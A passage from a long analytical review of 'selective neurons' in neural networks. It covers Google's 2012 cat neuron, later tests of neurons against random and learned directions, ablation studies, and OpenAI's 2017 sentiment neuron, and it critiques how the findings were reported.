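This trade-off also limits how selective the neuron could have been. Years later, Jeff Dean, one of the paper's authors, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, that the neuron turned on for head-on views of cats' faces "and not for much else". None of the 20 cut-offs gave an accuracy above 74.8%, so each produced at least about 7,160 errors. At a cut-off where the neuron fired on only 1% of the other pictures, or about 184, it must have missed nearly 7,000 of the 10,000 cats. Dean's description may fit the neuron's strongest activations, but at a cut-off where it fired for little besides cats, it would also have missed most of the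 cats.

### Weaknesses in the design

Le and colleagues chose the cat neuron using the same pictures they scored it on, so luck could have raised its accuracy. The untrained network is a partial control for this, because its best neuron came from the same kind of search and still reached only 66.0%. It is only partial because untrained neurons may behave more alike than trained ones, which would give the search fewer distinct candidates. But with 28,409 test pictures, chance typically moves a neuron's accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point. Even the luckiest of a million attempts would gain little more than one point, which is too little to explain the cat neuron's ten-point lead.

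The choice of test pictures is a more serious problem. The cats came from a dataset made for detecting cat heads, while the other pictures came from ImageNet. A neuron could have gained accuracy by responding to some difference between the two collections, such as how closely the photographer framed the subject. The face test had the same weakness, but the body test took all its pictures from one dataset, and its best neuron still reached 76.8% accuracy. Differences between collections are therefore less likely to explain the whole cat result, though they could still explain part of it.

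Most random ImageNet pictures are also easy to tell from cats. To test whether the neuron responded to cats in particular, the researchers would have needed many pictures of dogs, foxes and rabbits, and perhaps of human faces, which also have two eyes above a nose and mouth. They did not report how the neuron responded to any of these. A neuron that responded to any furry face could have scored about as well on their test.

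The experiments tested only selectivity. Le and colleagues reported the score of the best neuron for each category, so readers can't tell how close the second-best cat neuron came. The network's design suggests that it had several cat neurons. Neurons at different positions did not share weights, so detecting cats in different parts of the frame would probably have required different neurons. Dean said at the time that the network probably had others for side views of cats.

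The researchers also did not ablate or clamp the neuron, so the experiments give no evidence about its causal role. In an autoencoder, an obvious test would have been to fix the neuron's activation at its average and check whether the network reconstructed cat pictures less accurately.

The phrase "without labels" applies only to the network's training. The researchers still needed 10,000 pictures that they knew showed cats before they could tell which neuron to look at.

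### What the headlines added

Le and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the network was "sensitive to" cat faces. Elsewhere in the paper, they made the stronger claim that their results confirmed that the network had learned the concept of cat faces. They had therefore already inferred a learned concept from a modest accuracy.

*How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* (Markoff, 2012), published in the New York Times on 25 June 2012, reported that the network had "taught itself to recognize cats". Dean told Markoff that it had "basically invented the concept of a cat". Markoff also wrote that Google's "brain" had looked for cats when given 10 million YouTube images. But the network was trained to rebuild its input, and the researchers looked for cats after the training was over. Markoff described the cat picture as something the "Google brain" had assembled, but the researchers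 generated it with an optimization program to find out what would activate a neuron they had already chosen.

The headline also gave the wrong number of computers, since the network ran on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. Smithsonian Magazine's *With No Human Supervision, 16,000 Computers Learn to Recognize Cats* made the same mistake. Silicon Republic's *Google breakthrough* (2012) exaggerated the most, describing a project to simulate the entire human brain. Le and colleagues had pointed out that the human visual cortex alone has a million times more neurons and synapses than their network.

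Markoff's article was more careful than its headline. It included that comparison and quoted Andrew Ng, who led the project with Dean, calling the analogy between the network's weights and synapses "loose and frankly awful". Owano (2012), in *Google team*, also quoted Ng's warning, though under a headline about self-teaching computers.

In Google's announcement, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, Dean and Ng (2012) wrote that one neuron had learned "to respond strongly to pictures of... cats", which is a fair description of the finding. Their comparison of the network to a small "newborn brain" that had watched YouTube for a week was looser, because the network had seen only one still frame from each video. They did not mention the face neuron, which was the research paper's main result and was more accurate than the cat neuron.

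Neither Markoff nor Dean and Ng gave the cat neuron's accuracy or the 64.8% that always answering "no" would have scored. Without those numbers, readers could not tell that the neuron was a weak detector. The experiment supports the claim that, in a network trained without labels, the best of many neurons separated cat faces from random pictures clearly better than any neuron did before training. The broader claim that a network had discovered cats survived in popular accounts.

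### The ImageNet result and the return to labels

Le and colleagues also used the network to classify images into ImageNet categories. They first trained it without labels on YouTube and ImageNet pictures. Next, they added a classifier for each category on top of the highest layer, trained these classifiers with labels, and then adjusted the whole network.

The network chose the right category out of about 22,000 for 15.8% of pictures. Random guessing would be right less than 0.005% of the time, and the best earlier result the researchers knew of was 9.3%. The relative improvement over that result was 70%, which Markoff rounded up to "roughly doubling". Dean and Ng attributed the improvement to the use of unlabelled data, but in the paper's own control, the same network reached 13.6% when it started from random weights and learned only from labelled pictures. About two thirds of the gain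 therefore came without any unlabelled training, presumably from the network's size and design. On an older version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories, the network scored 16.1% without unlabelled training and 19.2% with it, compared with a previous record of 16.7%.

These results provide little evidence about the cat neuron, because the classifiers could use the whole top layer and the final round of training changed the weights that had produced the neuron.

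The project left Google's experimental laboratory, now called X, in 2012 and, according to X, became part of Google Brain. But the field soon moved away from training without labels. Later that year, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) presented the network now known as AlexNet. It had 60 million weights, about a seventeenth as many as the cat network, and learned from 1.3 million labelled pictures. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) dates the start of the deep learning revolution to AlexNet's success on the ImageNet challenge. In the following years, researchers improved the design of networks trained with labels, then trained them on much larger collections, including one of 300 million labelled images.

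A few groups kept training networks without labels. In *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (2015), Ni, Pearce and colleagues trained a three-layer network with 15 billion weights on about 99 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Training took eight days at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and they described the results as preliminary.

Siméoni and colleagues, most of them at Meta, later trained a network with seven billion weights on unlabelled images and found that training without labels now matches the best recent accuracies on ImageNet. Their method belongs to a line of work that learns mainly by comparing images, whereas the cat network learned by reconstructing them. To measure what such a network has learned, they train a linear probe on its features rather than searching for a single neuron that detects each category.

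## Tests of selective neurons in later image networks

Le and colleagues did not compare the cat neuron with random directions in its layer, report how many cats it missed, or remove it to see what the network lost. Over the following decade, other researchers ran these tests on image networks trained on labelled pictures, mostly AlexNet and its successors. Some of these networks sorted pictures into the 1,000 object categories of the ImageNet challenge, and others into 205 or 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and waterfalls, from a collection called Places.

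### Neurons compared with random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues questioned whether single neurons are special at all. To name a neuron, researchers usually look for pictures x that give a high value of

⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩

Here φ(x) lists the activations of every neuron in a layer, and eᵢ is a list of weights with 1 for neuron i and 0 for the others, so their product is neuron i's activation. Szegedy and colleagues ran the same search with random weights in place of eᵢ, which makes the product the layer's activation along a random direction.

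Szegedy and colleagues compared single neurons with random mixtures of neurons by looking at the pictures that activated each most strongly. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the top pictures for one neuron shared a round stroke near the bottom, and those for another shared a straight diagonal stroke. Random mixtures produced groups that looked just as tidy, such as digits with a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results with photographs. The team concluded that single neurons were no more meaningful than random mixtures.

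In "Intriguing properties of neural networks", Szegedy and colleagues also used the YouTube-trained network from the cat paper, which they called QuocNet, but for a different experiment. They trained a car classifier on its top layer and then found tiny changes to pictures that made the classifier miss the cars. Their result on random directions therefore doesn't come from the network that contained the cat neuron.

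The evidence was also informal, because Szegedy and colleagues judged groups of pictures by eye and did not score them. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, warned that people who inspect such pictures are more likely to notice a pattern they already expect. The top pictures for a random direction may also share a theme because of individual neurons. A random direction is a weighted sum of neurons, so if a few neurons sometimes fire far more strongly than the rest, the highest sums will come from pictures that strongly activate one of them.

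In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured how closely neurons matched visual concepts instead of judging the match by eye. They studied a layer of 256 neurons in a version of AlexNet trained on scenes. For each neuron, they marked the regions of the test pictures where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared them with labelled outlines of about 1,200 concepts. They counted a neuron as a detector if the intersection over union with some concept exceeded 0.04. The layer's score was the number of different concepts that had a detector.

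Bau and colleagues then rotated the layer's axes and counted again. For example, rotating two neurons by 45 degrees replaces their activations a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. If a is 1 only for cats and b is 1 only for lorries, the first new value is 0.71 for both, so it doesn't distinguish them. The rotated pair still contains all the information, because the next layer could reverse the rotation and recover a and b. They applied a random rotation to all 256 neurons together, which turned every axis into a random direction.

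The rotated layer had 80% fewer detectors than the original, though it should have had about as many if random directions were as meaningful as neurons. The number of detectors fell as the rotation grew. The same test in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) also found a significant drop, both in a network trained on scenes and in one trained on objects.

This comparison is better evidence than a few groups of top pictures, because it covers a whole layer and compares 256 neurons with 256 random directions. It shows that neurons in these networks match nameable concepts more often than random directions do. But the matches can be poor, since a score of 0.04 means that the two regions share only 4% of the pixels they cover together. The count also leaves out any concept the labels don't cover.

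### Neurons compared with learned directions

More recent studies set a harder standard. They compare neurons with directions that an algorithm has fitted to the layer's activations.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared neurons with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activations vary most. In a user study of AlexNet, people found the most important components significantly easier to interpret than the most important neurons. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, 42 components account for 80% of the variation in activations, whereas it takes 2,782 of the 4,096 neurons to account for as much. Some of this difference is guaranteed, because no other 42 perpendicular directions can account for more variation than the top 42 components. The user study is more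 informative because its result was not guaranteed in this way.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared single neurons with learned directions in two image networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, using three online experiments with 481 participants. They found the directions with dictionary learning, a family of methods that includes modern sparse autoencoders and describes each activation pattern as a combination of a few recurring ones. A neuron or direction counted as interpretable if people could recognize a common visual pattern in the pictures that activated it most and pick out the same pattern in new pictures. The directions were more interpretable than the neurons in all three experiments, and the difference was larger in deeper layers, where one would expect neurons for whole objects.

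Colin and colleagues also found ResNet50 more interpretable than VGG16, but only when they used learned directions instead of individual neurons. ResNet50's concepts seem to line up less well with its neurons than VGG16's do, so testing neurons alone would not have revealed the difference.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, also found that learned directions scored higher than neurons, but they used a computer program instead of human judges. The program scored a direction by how similar the five pictures that activated it most looked. They checked the program against human answers from an earlier experiment. In that experiment, people saw nine pictures that strongly activated a neuron and nine that barely did, then guessed which of two new pictures would activate it. The program predicted people's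 choices only moderately well. It did best in early layers, where the area under the curve reached 0.71 (0.5 would be guessing).

For that reason, Klindt and colleagues concentrated on one early layer of a ResNet50. They sorted its activation patterns into clusters and took one direction from each. The images that activated these directions most strongly were more alike than those for single neurons. This advantage was largest when they measured similarity by colour and smallest when they used object category, so the result provides little evidence about neurons for things like cats.

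These three studies are consistent with the rotation test, because a neuron can match a concept better than a random direction does but worse than a direction chosen to fit the data. For instance, the best direction for cats might put most of its weight on one neuron and small weights on several others. Klindt and colleagues mention a common explanation for why concepts line up with neurons at all, which is that the activation rule acts on each neuron separately. Rotating the layer before applying the rule would change the results, so training can favor some axes over others.

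The experiments by Colin and colleagues and by Klindt and colleagues also rely on the pictures that activate a direction most strongly, so they don't measure how many instances of a pattern fail to activate it.

### Counting misses and false alarms

Gale and colleagues, who described the butterfly neuron that failed to respond to many butterflies, wanted to count such failures. They recorded 5,210 neurons in AlexNet's last three hidden layers while the network processed 721,536 ImageNet pictures, then scored the same neurons with several measures.

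The measures gave very different results. Of the 2,239 neurons tested in the last hidden layer, 1,487 scored above 0.9 on the selectivity index, which uses average activations. For only 14 neurons, more than 90% of the 60 pictures that activated them most strongly came from one category. No neuron was a perfect detector, which would respond more strongly to every picture of its category than to any other picture.

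Averages can make a neuron look more selective than it is because they hide the variation between individual pictures. The butterfly neuron's mean activation was about 39 on monarchs, and its index of 0.92 implies a mean of about 1.6 on everything else. But the collection had 580 other pictures for every monarch, so if even a small fraction of them activated the neuron strongly, they could outnumber the monarchs.

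Measuring precision over the 60 strongest pictures also makes a neuron look more selective than it is, because it sets the cut-off where the neuron performs best. An earlier study had called a neuron an object detector if its precision on these pictures was above 75%, which means at least 46 of the 60. The data contained 1,241 monarchs, so a neuron could qualify with only 46 of them, or 3.7%, above the cut-off. Gale and colleagues therefore lowered the cut-off for each neuron until the first picture from another category appeared, and measured what share of the neuron's category was above it. For the best neuron in the network, this was 8% of the monarchs.

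They also looked for each neuron's best compromise between misses and false alarms, using a measure called informedness:

informedness = recall − share of other pictures above the cut-off

The score is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a neuron that fires equally often on everything. The highest score was 0.91, for another neuron that responded to monarch butterflies, but Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the pictures that activated it above its cut-off did not show monarchs.

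That percentage looks slightly too high. A score of 0.91 means that at most 9% of the other pictures, or about 64,800, could pass the cut-off, and if all 1,241 monarchs passed too, 98% of the firings would be false. The difference doesn't affect their argument, but the figure also makes the neuron look worse than it is, because monarchs are so rare in the collection. If the neuron fired on 97% of monarchs and 6% of other pictures, only about one firing in 37 would be a monarch, so it would be a poor monarch detector by itself. But its firing would still be strong evidence for a monarch, because that proportion is roughly 16 times the proportion of monarchs in the collection.

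Gale and colleagues concluded that none of the neurons should be called an object detector. Their test may even have made the neurons look more selective than they are, since it used only pictures that AlexNet had classified correctly. But they tested hidden neurons only against ImageNet's categories, so a neuron that precisely detects a pattern common on monarchs but also found elsewhere would fail as a butterfly detector. They acknowledge that the butterfly neuron responds to some unknown feature of this sort.

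To see whether people could name such features, they generated pictures that strongly activated each neuron and asked volunteers whether the pictures had an object in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59% of the output neurons, which the network had learned to match to categories. Agreement was that high for only 4% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer and 3% in the layer after it.

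Another well-known neuron also responds strikingly to a concept without detecting it reliably. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found an aeroplane neuron in a version of VGG16 trained only on scene labels, such as "airfield" and "hangar". None of the labels identified aeroplanes, so this neuron is more like the cat neuron than the butterfly neuron is. A simple cut-off on the aeroplane neuron's activation separated ImageNet's two aeroplane categories from the other categories with 85.6% accuracy, giving aeroplanes and everything else equal weight.

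That accuracy corresponds to an informedness of 0.71. The neuron clearly responded to something about aeroplanes, although it had not been trained on the word. But if it was equally accurate on images with and without aeroplanes, only about one in 85 of the ImageNet images that activated it would show an aeroplane.

Some artificial networks do have perfectly selective neurons. Gale and colleagues cite earlier work by Bowers and others on small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. These networks developed neurons that responded to a single letter or word and nothing else, but only when the networks had to hold several words in memory at once. If each word is represented by a pattern across many neurons, the patterns for different words can blend together and become ambiguous. An image classifier processes one picture at a time, so selective neurons may be less useful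 to it. Gale and colleagues add that the recurrent networks were much smaller, which could also explain the difference.

### Removing selective neurons

A neuron that detects a concept poorly could still be essential to a network. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, a DeepMind team led by Ari Morcos tested whether selective neurons matter more than others. They cited the papers on the cat neuron and the sentiment neuron as examples of researchers' focus on selective neurons.

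The team set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network did on new pictures. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, which is close to no relationship. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. Most of that correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer ImageNet network, removing selective neurons did no more damage than removing others.

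The team found that fixing neurons at their average did more harm in the CIFAR-10 networks than setting them to zero, so using the average is not always less disruptive. Zero may be the more normal value for a neuron that is inactive on most pictures.

The DeepMind team suggested that highly selective neurons might even harm a network, and that studying them could mislead researchers. But they based this on overall performance, which can hide the loss of an entire category.

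Suppose a network sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, with 50 test pictures in each, and gets 30,000 of the 50,000 right. Removing neuron A makes it misclassify every picture in one category, where it previously got 40 right. Removing neuron B makes it misclassify one more picture in every category.

| | Before removal | Without neuron A | Without neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the worst-hit category | 40 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
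| Correct answers overall | 30,000 | 29,960 | 29,000 |
| Overall accuracy | 60.00% | 59.92% | 58.00% |

Neuron B looks 25 times as important as neuron A when measured by overall accuracy, but without A the network can no longer recognize one category at all. If removing A also gave 40 other categories one more correct answer each, overall accuracy would not change.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found this pattern in real networks. Removing a neuron that responded to beds from a scene-trained AlexNet lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and 15% on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50%. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on some category by over 10%.

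With 365 categories and only 200 test pictures in each, the worst-hit category will always lose some accuracy by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer at random, set one of the new axes to zero and rotated back, which removes a random direction instead of a neuron. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, the worst-hit category generally lost more accuracy when they removed a neuron than when they removed a random direction. This extends the rotation test, which had covered what neurons respond to, to how the network uses them.

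When Zhou and colleagues looked at single categories, they found that removing a more selective neuron tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy for the worst-hit category. A simple classifier given a neuron's selectivity scores for all 365 categories could predict which category would lose the most accuracy 38% of the time, compared with less than 0.3% for guessing. Zhou and colleagues also confirmed the DeepMind result for overall accuracy, but that result doesn't justify ignoring selective neurons.

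### How many neurons a category needs

Removing single neurons caused large but rarely total losses in accuracy, so other neurons must carry some of the same information. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five most important neurons for a category, accuracy on that category fell by about 28% on average. Removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing the same number of random neurons made almost no difference.

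Bau and colleagues (2020) studied groups of neurons in VGG16's last convolutional layer, which has 512 neurons. They ranked the neurons by how much removing each one reduced accuracy for a category on the training pictures, then removed groups of them and tested the network on new pictures. The network had to tell one category from all the others, and the two sides were weighted equally, so guessing would score 50%.

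| Neurons removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network therefore needed about 20 neurons to recognize ski resorts and hardly used the other 492. Removing the top 20 neurons for each of the other categories similarly left an average accuracy of 53.0%. The four most important neurons for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, and removing just those four lowered accuracy to 64.0%. None of them was a ski resort neuron, so the network seems to have combined several simpler concepts, each of which it also used for other scenes. Neurons that mattered to many categories were the easiest to match with a concept.

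Bau and colleagues also changed neurons in networks that generate images. In a network that generated images of churches, removing 20 tree neurons erased more than half of the area covered by trees and left other objects intact. Activating 20 door neurons added doors to buildings, but not to trees or the sky. These neurons affect the output, but their effect depends on activity in the rest of the network.

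The number of neurons that share a concept also depends on training. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with dropout, randomly switching off half of the layer's neurons at a time during training. Removing a single neuron from that layer then reduced accuracy on any one category much less than it did without dropout. Dropout made the network only 2% less accurate overall.

### Training networks to have less selective neurons

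Removing a neuron tests a network that has already learned to rely on it. As Leavitt and Morcos point out, it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, they tested this by changing what training rewards:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

Training minimizes the loss, so a positive α encourages selective neurons and a negative α discourages them. With α at zero, a ResNet18 trained on a reduced version of ImageNet had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. Even when selectivity fell to a third of its usual level, accuracy was no lower than normal. Every positive α tested reduced accuracy, and the largest reduced it to about 25%.

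Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalty had only moved selectivity from single neurons to mixtures of them. They searched for the weighted sums of neurons with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the category detectors had not simply moved into mixtures.

These results show that an image network can work well with neurons far less selective than those it normally learns. They don't show that the selective neurons in an ordinary network are useless, and the losses Zhou and colleagues measured suggest they aren't. The penalty applied only to selectivity for the network's output categories. A neuron for wheels or fur would help with many categories and could have a low selectivity score, so the penalty might not affect it.

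*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) presents evidence that selective neurons help networks learn during the first passes through the training data. A network might need these neurons early in training and depend on them less once it has learned the task. In a follow-up study, Leavitt and Morcos found that lower selectivity made networks better at handling naturally degraded pictures but more vulnerable to deliberately misleading ones.

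By 2025, Dey and colleagues had compared removing neurons from AlexNet with removing learned directions, in this case principal components. They started with the neurons and components whose activations varied most. In most layers, removing components hurt accuracy more. This is evidence that the network's computation is spread across neurons, but the comparison favours the components. A leading component captures more of a layer's variation than any single neuron can, so removing ten components takes out more of the layer's activity than removing ten neurons.

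### Implications for the cat neuron

These later networks differ from the one that Le and colleagues trained, so their results can only suggest what the same tests would have found. The cat neuron probably matched cats better than a typical random direction would, since the training objective favoured particular axes. Rotating the filters and reconstruction weights together would not affect how well the network could copy its input, but it would change the objective's second term, which rewards the network for having few active pooling units. That doesn't guarantee that cats lined up with one of the favoured axes, and the newer studies of learned directions suggest that a weighted combination of neurons would have detected cats better than the cat neuron did.

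The cat neuron was a weaker detector than the neurons that Gale and colleagues did not classify as detectors. Its accuracy of 74.8% on its test set means its informedness was at most 0.61 at every cut-off Le and colleagues tried, compared with 0.91 for the best monarch butterfly neuron in AlexNet. The comparison is rough because the test pictures differed and AlexNet had been trained on labelled pictures of butterflies.

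Given the removal experiments, the cat neuron plausibly had some causal role, but the network probably did not depend on it alone. VGG16 needed about 20 neurons to recognize a typical scene, even though its filters work at every position in a picture. The cat network's filters each covered only one position, so it probably used more neurons to recognize cats.

Le and colleagues could have tested this with the version of their network that sorted pictures into about 22,000 ImageNet categories. They would have needed to remove the neuron, measure the drop in accuracy on the cat categories alone, and compare it with the drop from removing random directions from the same layer. Overall accuracy would have been useless because completely losing one average-sized category would lower it by less than 0.005 percentage points.

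## The sentiment neuron of 2017

Like the cat network, the model behind the sentiment neuron learned without labels, but it learned from text. Radford and colleagues trained it at OpenAI on 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes. Its only task was to predict the next byte, which in ordinary English text is one character. The researchers chose reviews because they wanted to know whether such a low-level task could teach a model about sentiment, meaning whether a writer's opinion is favourable. They expected the model to learn something about sentiment, but they did not set out to find it in a single neuron.

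### A model with 4,096 memory cells

The model was a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which processes text one byte at a time. Each unit has a memory cell that holds one number, the cell state, and carries it forward from byte to byte. For a single unit, the update is

new state = f × old state + i × g

Here f and i are "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates at every byte. The forget gate f sets how much of the old state the cell keeps, and the input gate i sets how much of the new content g, a number between −1 and 1, it adds. If f is 1 and i is 0, the state doesn't change, so a cell can hold a value over a long passage. If a cell's state is 0.8 after some praise and the review then becomes negative, f might be 0.5, i might be 1 and g might be −0.9. The new state would then be 0.5 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.9 = −0.5.

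The rest of the network receives the unit's output, o × tanh(new state). The output gate o is a third number between 0 and 1, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

Radford and colleagues used one layer of 4,096 units. They chose a "multiplicative" LSTM, in which the current byte also changes how the units' previous outputs affect the update, because it learned faster than an ordinary LSTM. One pass through the reviews took about a month on four graphics processors. The trained model reached 1.12 bits per byte, so it gave the correct next byte a geometric average probability of about 46%.

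The researchers turned each text into numbers by setting the model's states to zero, running the whole text through the model and recording the 4,096 final cell states after applying tanh. The model has no other record of what came earlier, so these states must contain whatever information remains from the text.

### Earlier cells for quotations and line lengths

Two years earlier, *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) reported LSTM cells that tracked simpler properties of text, in networks trained on *War and Peace* and the Linux source code. One cell's value started high on each line and fell steadily until the line ended. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or rose in value as the code became more deeply indented. During training, the networks could learn directly only from connections up to 100 characters apart,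 but the quotation cell kept its value through a quotation of about 230 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suspected that such cells first learned from short quotations and then generalized to longer ones.

The evidence for these cells was text coloured according to their values. Karpathy and colleagues also found that the network was clearly better at predicting the novel's line breaks, which came about every 70 characters, than a model that used only the previous 20 characters. The network therefore probably tracked line length somehow, but they did not remove the line-length cell to test whether the predictions depended on it. In a blog post, Karpathy estimated that about 5% of the cells had an interpretable function and called some of the conclusions "slightly hand-wavy", because the network's state was largely distributed. Radford and colleagues saw the sentiment neuron as a scaled-up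 example of the same phenomenon.

### How a probe led to one unit

Radford and colleagues first tested all 4,096 values together. They trained a linear probe on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, to separate positive sentences from negative ones. The probe was right 91.8% of the time, compared with 90.2% for the previous best system, a combination of 30 models. According to OpenAI's announcement of the result, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the probe needed only 232 labelled sentences to match that system, which had learned from 6,920.

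The probe was a logistic regression, which converts the weighted sum of the values into a probability. With 4,096 weights and only a few hundred sentences, a probe can easily fit accidental patterns. To prevent this, the researchers added an L1 penalty, so that training minimized

error on the labelled sentences + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₄₀₉₆|)

where the w's are the weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They noticed that the resulting probe used surprisingly few units. When they compared how much each unit contributed on several datasets, they found one that tracked sentiment by itself.

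### Why an L1 penalty favours a single unit

An L1 penalty can leave a unit out even if it carries exactly the same information as the unit the probe uses. If unit B has 0.9 times the value of unit A on every text, a probe that needs 1 × A can get it from A, B or a combination of the two. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, ranks these options differently from an L1 penalty.

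| | Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B alone | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.55 |

All three probes make identical predictions, but the L1 penalty is lowest for the probe that uses only A, and the L2 penalty is lowest for the one that divides the weight between A and B. Someone looking at the L1 probe's weights would conclude that B had nothing to do with sentiment. If B were an exact copy of A, every way of dividing the weight between them would have the same L1 penalty, so the choice would be arbitrary. Zou and Hastie (2005) proved this in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. They also pointed out that when a group of inputs are very similar but not identical, the L1 penalty tends to select just one of them.

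The penalty can't make a poor unit predict sentiment well, however. If each of 500 units held a small, different piece of the information about sentiment, a probe that used only one of them would make many errors, and using more units would reduce the error by more than it increased the penalty.

The success of the L1 probe is some evidence that sentiment lined up with individual units. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved that rotating the axes of the inputs, as in the rotation test on image networks, does not change the predictions of logistic regression with an L2 penalty. With an L1 penalty the predictions do change, and the model learns from few examples only if a few of the original inputs are enough to predict the label. In one of Ng's experiments, with 100 training examples and a single relevant input among as many as 1,000,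 L1 regression stayed accurate while the error of L2 regression rose towards 50%. Radford and colleagues found that L1 worked better than L2 with very few labels, and took this as a clue that most units were irrelevant to sentiment. But L1 would have the same advantage if the other units were redundant.

### How well one unit separates reviews

The researchers then tested the unit alone on IMDB film reviews. They fitted a single cut-off to its final value and classified every review above it as positive. This classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 91.87% for a strong method that had learned from labelled reviews which words and short phrases mark a review as positive or negative. A probe using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%, and the best system at the time reached 94.09%. The test set has 25,000 reviews, so adding the other 4,095 units corrected a net of about 145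 errors.

This makes the sentiment neuron a much better detector than the cat neuron. Half of the IMDB test reviews are positive, so guessing scores 50%, and an accuracy of 92.30% corresponds to an informedness of 0.85. The cat neuron's informedness was at most 0.61. But the IMDB collection leaves out reviews with middling ratings, which would be harder to classify. Radford and colleagues report in a later version of the paper that the best unit of a second model scored 92.42%, so the first result was not specific to one training run.

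A histogram of the unit's final values on IMDB reviews has two peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive. The histogram covers the whole test, which makes it better evidence than a few top-activating examples. But every text in it is a film review with a strong opinion. It can't show how the unit responds to a news report or a recipe, or whether the unit responds to sentiment or to something that usually accompanies a good review, such as exclamation marks.

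The researchers also coloured the text of six reviews by the unit's value at each character. Words such as "best" and "horrendous" shifted the value sharply. OpenAI reported that in a sentence about something that "got lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion. The unit therefore did more than react to single words. Radford and colleagues chose the six reviews at random from 100 with high contrast, so these examples probably show the unit at its clearest.

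Based on the traces, the researchers described the unit's value as a running estimate of local sentiment, which can differ from the verdict of the whole review. For example, a review that praises a film for three paragraphs and ends with a complaint about the sound could leave the unit at a negative value.

### Other kinds of text

The model did less well on longer texts and unfamiliar subjects. Radford and colleagues tested it on 598,000 Yelp reviews of businesses. A probe using all the units reached 95.22% accuracy, slightly below the 95.64% of a simple classifier that used the 500,000 most common words and phrases. The probe's accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled reviews, rising by little more than one percentage point as the number of labels grew ten-thousandfold.

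The researchers suggested that a model trained on product reviews had learned little about hospitality, location or atmosphere, and gave too much weight to the last few sentences of a long review. They added that a linear probe on fixed values eventually stops improving, even with more labels.

The results were worse on sentences that weren't from reviews. In one test, the model rated how closely two sentences were related in meaning, using descriptions of images and videos such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish". Its scores had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings, compared with 0.87 for the best earlier system. These experiments used the whole layer, so they don't measure the sentiment neuron directly, but they suggest that the finding applies to sentiment in reviews and not necessarily to sentiment in general.

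### Generating reviews with the unit held fixed

Unlike Le and colleagues, Radford and colleagues also held their neuron at a fixed value, either 1 or −1 (the ends of its range), while the model generated reviews. OpenAI described the unit as a "direct dial" for sentiment.

The evidence consists of ten printed samples, five for each setting. Most match the intended sentiment. One of the positive samples begins "Best hammock ever!", and one of the negative samples calls the product "A waste of time and money". But three of the negative samples open with praise, including one that begins "Great little item" and then complains mildly about attaching it to a crib, and one positive sample is barely coherent. The researchers acknowledged that the negative reviews sometimes contained positive sentences. They thought this might reflect the training data, which had over five times as many five-star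 as one-star reviews.

The same imbalance makes the five positive samples weak evidence, because the model would presumably have generated mostly favourable reviews anyway. The negative samples are stronger evidence. If the model normally generated a negative review one time in six, only about one in 300 sets of five would contain at least four negative reviews. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation even if the crib review counts as a failure, provided that the samples were random, as Radford and colleagues state.

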